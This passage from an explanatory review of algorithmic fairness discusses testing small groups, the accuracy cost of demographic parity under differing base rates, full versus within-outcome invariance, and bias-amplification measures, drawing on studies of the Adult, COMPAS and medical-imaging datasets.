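An auditor can also set a minimum group size, which removes the noisiest rates, but Lum and colleagues warn that excluding people from the analysis may further marginalise them. Němeček and colleagues accept that ignoring small groups is inadequate but still see merit in checking every group that has enough data. Merging categories has a similar drawback. Foulds and colleagues combined Native Americans with "other" on Adult, and Asians and Native Americans with "other" on COMPAS, so their results don't show how each of these groups fares separately.

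*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* keeps every group and tests whether chance could explain the gap between that group and everyone else. It uses a standard large-sample test when all four counts (people inside and outside the class, for the group and for the rest) are at least 30, and Bayesian intervals otherwise. In an audit of COMPAS repeated on 20 random splits of the data, a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap flagged unfairness for one small group in about half of the splits, while the test never did. For a large group on Adult, the test found a significant gap that the fixed limit missed. No single limit on γ separated the significant gaps from the others.

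A test of this kind can't rule out over-representation in a small group. If half the population is in a class, a group of ten needs at least nine members in that class for the test to detect over-representation. If 90% of the population is in the class, the group needs at least 35 members, all in the class. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% error rate for each, an auditor should expect about one even if the code is perfectly fair, unless the test corrects for the number of groups.

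*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns these intervals into a score called significant excess. The score is 0 if a group's interval contains zero, and otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap of 0.20 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 scores 0.05, and the same gap with an interval from −0.05 to 0.45 scores 0. The paper also uses the idea in training, to stop a model from sacrificing accuracy to correct disparities that exist only in its training sample. That risk seems high for a penalty on ε, which always acts on the most extreme pair of groups. But a real disparity in a small group can also score 0, so the score gives the least weight to the people with the least data, which is the weakness that critics see in γ.

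## What does parity in a code cost, and is it the right aim?

All four metrics reach their best value when code rates are equal, so even an accurate measurement is only useful if equal rates are a sensible aim. The main argument against this aim is that groups often differ in the outcome a later model has to predict, in which case equal rates force the model to make mistakes.

### The base-rate limit

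*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower limit on those mistakes. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates of two groups. A classifier that satisfies parity predicts the outcome for the same share r of each group.

1. In the first group, a share π₀ has the outcome, but the classifier predicts it for a share r. It must therefore be wrong about at least |π₀ − r| of the group.
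2. By the same reasoning, it is wrong about at least |π₁ − r| of the second group.
3. Wherever r lies, these two distances add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|, so the two error rates do too.

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. Any income classifier that satisfies parity therefore has error rates for men and women that add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more.

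The choice of r determines which group the errors fall on. If the classifier predicts a high income for 31.0% of each group, it can be right about every man but must be wrong about at least 19.7% of women. If it predicts a high income for 11.3% of each group, the errors can all fall on men. Men make up 67% of the dataset, so the lowest possible overall error is 6.4% in the first case and 13.3% in the second. Maximising overall accuracy would therefore shift the errors to women, the smaller group. They would be wrongly classed as high earners, which might help them get a loan but could also mean they are charged higher prices.

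If parity is only approximate and the classifier's parity gap is g, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls to |π₀ − π₁| − g, where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' base rates. A code that just meets the 80% level for gender limits g to 0.111, so the error rates of any income prediction based only on that code add up to at least 8.6 percentage points.

### The cost in practice

The limit rules out a perfect classifier, but real classifiers are often well above it already. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult, then trained it again with an adversary that tries to predict gender from the code:

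| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 15.7% | 27.5 points |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 36.0 points |

Raising the weight to 5 removed 83% of the parity gap and added only 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points and hardly reduced the gap further. In this experiment, the error added by pursuing parity therefore depended much more on the weight the researchers chose than on the base-rate limit.

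Zhao and Gordon also prove that equal code distributions can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the outcome is predictable and the best prediction rule is nearly the same for both groups. On Adult, the difference between the error rates fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) covers two other aims, equal error rates and equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies both, even when base rates differ.

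Whether parity is worth the loss also depends on who will use the code. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, imagine a credit bureau that cleans data before giving it to a bank, with a regulator overseeing both. They use the term "cost of mistrust" for what the bank loses compared with a trusted user who has all the data. The cleaning restrains the bank equally whether or not it would discriminate. An organisation that makes all its own decisions has less reason to accept this loss, since it can check those decisions directly.

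### Equal codes among people with the same outcome

An alternative is to require equal code rates only among people with the same outcome. The earlier encoder, which puts 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in a "high risk" class, meets this requirement. But its overall code rates are 26% for group 1, where 10% of people are sick, and 38% for group 2, where 30% are. The p%-rule value is 68 and ε is 0.38, so the code fails the 80% test.

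To reach parity, the encoder has to treat sick or healthy people differently in the two groups. For example, it could lower group 2's rate to 26% by putting only 40% of that group's sick members in the "high risk" class. All four metrics would then be perfect, but a sick person in group 2 would be half as likely to be recognised as sick as a sick person in group 1. This conflicts with Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

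The conflict is general. If the class contains a share t of the sick people and a share f of the healthy people in each group, the code rates differ by (π₁ − π₀) × (t − f), which here is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal (π₁ = π₀) or the class carries no information about sickness (t = f).

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues compare the two aims for continuous codes. Full invariance requires the code to have the same distribution in every group. Within-outcome invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome and implies equalized odds.

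They tested both on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the base rates differ more, they removed half of the people with the outcome from the group where it was rarer. AUC measures how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The equalized-odds gap is larger when the groups' true or false positive rates differ more.

| Data | AUC: ordinary | AUC: full | AUC: within-outcome | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: full | Odds gap: within-outcome |
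|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

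The trade-off was starkest on the Dutch data, where full invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Within-outcome invariance kept nearly all the accuracy but left a parity gap of 0.27, which is a large disparity under demographic parity.

The pattern isn't universal. On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, full invariance also narrowed the odds gap, and on the X-rays it lowered AUC by only 0.01. This is compatible with the theory, since the theoretical result is only that full invariance can't bring the odds gap to zero in an informative model when base rates differ, not that the gap must grow. The X-ray codes were also still some way from full invariance, since probes could predict a patient's sex from them with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. On the communities data, within-outcome invariance widened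 the odds gap, but one group there had very few records.

Parikh and colleagues plotted 2,040 evaluations, and none fell below the base-rate limit. They cite a later paper by McNamara and colleagues for that limit.

Within-outcome invariance also has drawbacks. In the invented example, 31% of people labeled "high risk" in group 1 are sick, compared with 63% in group 2, so a doctor can't read the label the same way for both. If the sick members of one group are more severely ill, the code also has to leave out that difference. And training requires a recorded outcome for each person, which doesn't exist for a trait like "hard-working".

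Its advantage is that, like equalized odds, it still holds when base rates change in the way Asiaee and Aryan studied, whereas full invariance does not. Parikh and colleagues trained models on equal base rates and then made the rates differ. The parity gap of the fully invariant model rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the odds gap of the other model stayed low, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

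Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer full invariance over within-outcome invariance. That seems too strong when a code has no recorded outcome or the outcome records are disputed.

### Can removing group information make predictions better?

Some researchers remove group information hoping to improve accuracy, particularly for a disadvantaged group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that this can't work if new patients resemble those in the training data. They distinguish features that a disease causes from features that reflect group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

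1. An ideal model uses skin colour only if it helps to predict the recorded diagnosis. If it doesn't help, the code contains no skin colour to remove.
2. If it does help in the training data, it also helps with new patients who resemble that data, so removing it makes predictions worse.

The first step describes a model with unlimited data. Real models often store more information than they need, and Parikh and colleagues found that all their ordinary models did. It may therefore be possible to remove some of it with little loss, although the second step still gives no reason to expect a gain.

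Jones and colleagues tested the argument with 660 training runs on five sets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. When the new patients resembled those in the training data, removing group information kept accuracy roughly the same or lowered it for both groups, on all eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

Jones and colleagues then damaged the training data for one group, by corrupting images, dropping cases or changing diagnoses, and tested on undamaged data. Removing group information helped the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to identify from an image. Where the group was hard to identify, removal made predictions worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal the group overlap with those that reveal the disease. Real biases may be messier than these artificial ones. They are also difficult to test for because,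 as the researchers point out, anyone who had an unbiased dataset to test on could simply train on it.

### When the records reflect injustice

All of these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes. Suppose that 30% of each of two groups commit an offence, but the police record 80% of the offenders in group 1 and 40% of those in group 2. The recorded base rates are then 24% and 12%. A classifier that identified exactly the people who had offended would satisfy parity, but measured against the records it would be wrong for 6% of group 1 and 18% of group 2. A classifier that copied the records would appear perfect but miss those same people. The base-rate limit applies to the recorded outcome, but it is zero for actual offending because both groups offend at the same rate.

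Even correct records can also be a poor basis for decisions. Foulds and colleagues argue that unfair conditions can lower students' real performance, and so their grades. They treat predicting grades as a statistical problem and admitting students as a policy question, in which accuracy need not be the main goal.

They also found that accuracy fell only modestly. On COMPAS, training for ε = 0 reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%, while ε measured by soft counts fell from 0.773 to 0.180. On Adult, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, to 81.1%. That loss is larger than it looks, because predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners a model identifies with the share of its high-income predictions that are right, fell from 0.602 to 0.470.

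Equal rates may bring a code closer to the truth when injustice has made the records wrong. If the records accurately reflect the effects of injustice, equal rates make predictions less accurate and have to be justified by what people are owed. That is easier to argue for university places than for medical care, where ignoring an illness that injustice caused would add to the harm.

### Two intermediate measures

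Foulds and colleagues offer two measures for people who don't regard every difference between groups as unfair.

DF bias amplification is the ε of a model's outputs minus the ε of the recorded outcomes. A positive value means the largest ratio between groups is bigger in the model's outputs than in the data. On Adult, the ordinary classifier scored 0.210 by hard counts, so its largest ratio was 1.23 times the one in the data. On COMPAS it scored 0.351, a factor of 1.42. Foulds and colleagues describe ε and the amplification as informal upper and lower bounds on unfairness, for cases where nobody knows how much of the recorded difference is due to oppression.

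They also trained classifiers to avoid amplification, by penalising a classifier's ε only when it exceeded the data's ε. This did not reduce accuracy on Adult, and reduced it by 0.8 points on COMPAS. On COMPAS, amplification fell from 0.233 to −0.130 by soft counts, but only from 0.351 to 0.338 by hard counts.

The measure has two weaknesses that follow from its definition. It can't detect a reversal. If the model swaps the two groups' rates, so that group 1 goes from twice group 2's rate to half of it, the amplification is zero. The measure can also be misleading for a latent code whose classes are more common than the outcome. Suppose 5% of one group and 10% of another have a high income, while a code class meant to represent earning power contains 45% of the first group and 55% of the second. ε falls from 0.69 in the data to 0.20 in the code, so the amplification is −0.49, although the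 gap between the groups has doubled from 5 points to 10.

Differential fairness with confounders accounts for a legitimate reason for groups to differ, such as the university department people apply to. The auditor computes ε within each department and reports the highest value. Suppose one department admits 90% of applicants from every group and another admits 10%. If nine tenths of group 1 apply to the first department and nine tenths of group 2 apply to the second, ε is 0 within each department. Overall, the university admits 82% of group 1 and 18% of group 2, which gives an ε of 1.52. This example contradicts a theorem stated by Foulds and colleagues that the value within departments limits the overall ε. An auditor using the measure should therefore report the overall ε as well.

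Someone also has to decide which reasons are legitimate. Islam, Keya and colleagues note that gender discrimination varies by field of study and strongly influences which subjects women choose. If women avoid a department because it treats them badly, comparing applicants within departments hides part of the discrimination.

The same choice arises for the length-of-stay code. A hospital could compute ε for age among patients with equally severe illness, which would allow older patients longer stays if they are sicker. If it did the same for race, ε would also leave out differences in severity caused by worse access to care.

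### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement over parity is about facts. Evidence collected independently of the police could help to show whether a gap in arrests reflects a gap in offending. Data can also show how much accuracy a particular code loses and whether base rates are likely to change. Jones and colleagues add that diseases can differ between populations in frequency and appearance for known physiological reasons, and they would have a domain expert judge whether a difference is fair.

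An expert can often explain what caused a difference between groups without settling what to do about it. Two people might agree that poverty lowered one group's exam results and that those results still predict university grades. One may think places should go to the applicants likely to get the best grades, and the other that a university should make up for disadvantages its applicants didn't choose. Better data wouldn't settle that disagreement, or how much accuracy to give up for a lower ε, or whether men or women should bear the errors when an income classifier has to satisfy parity.
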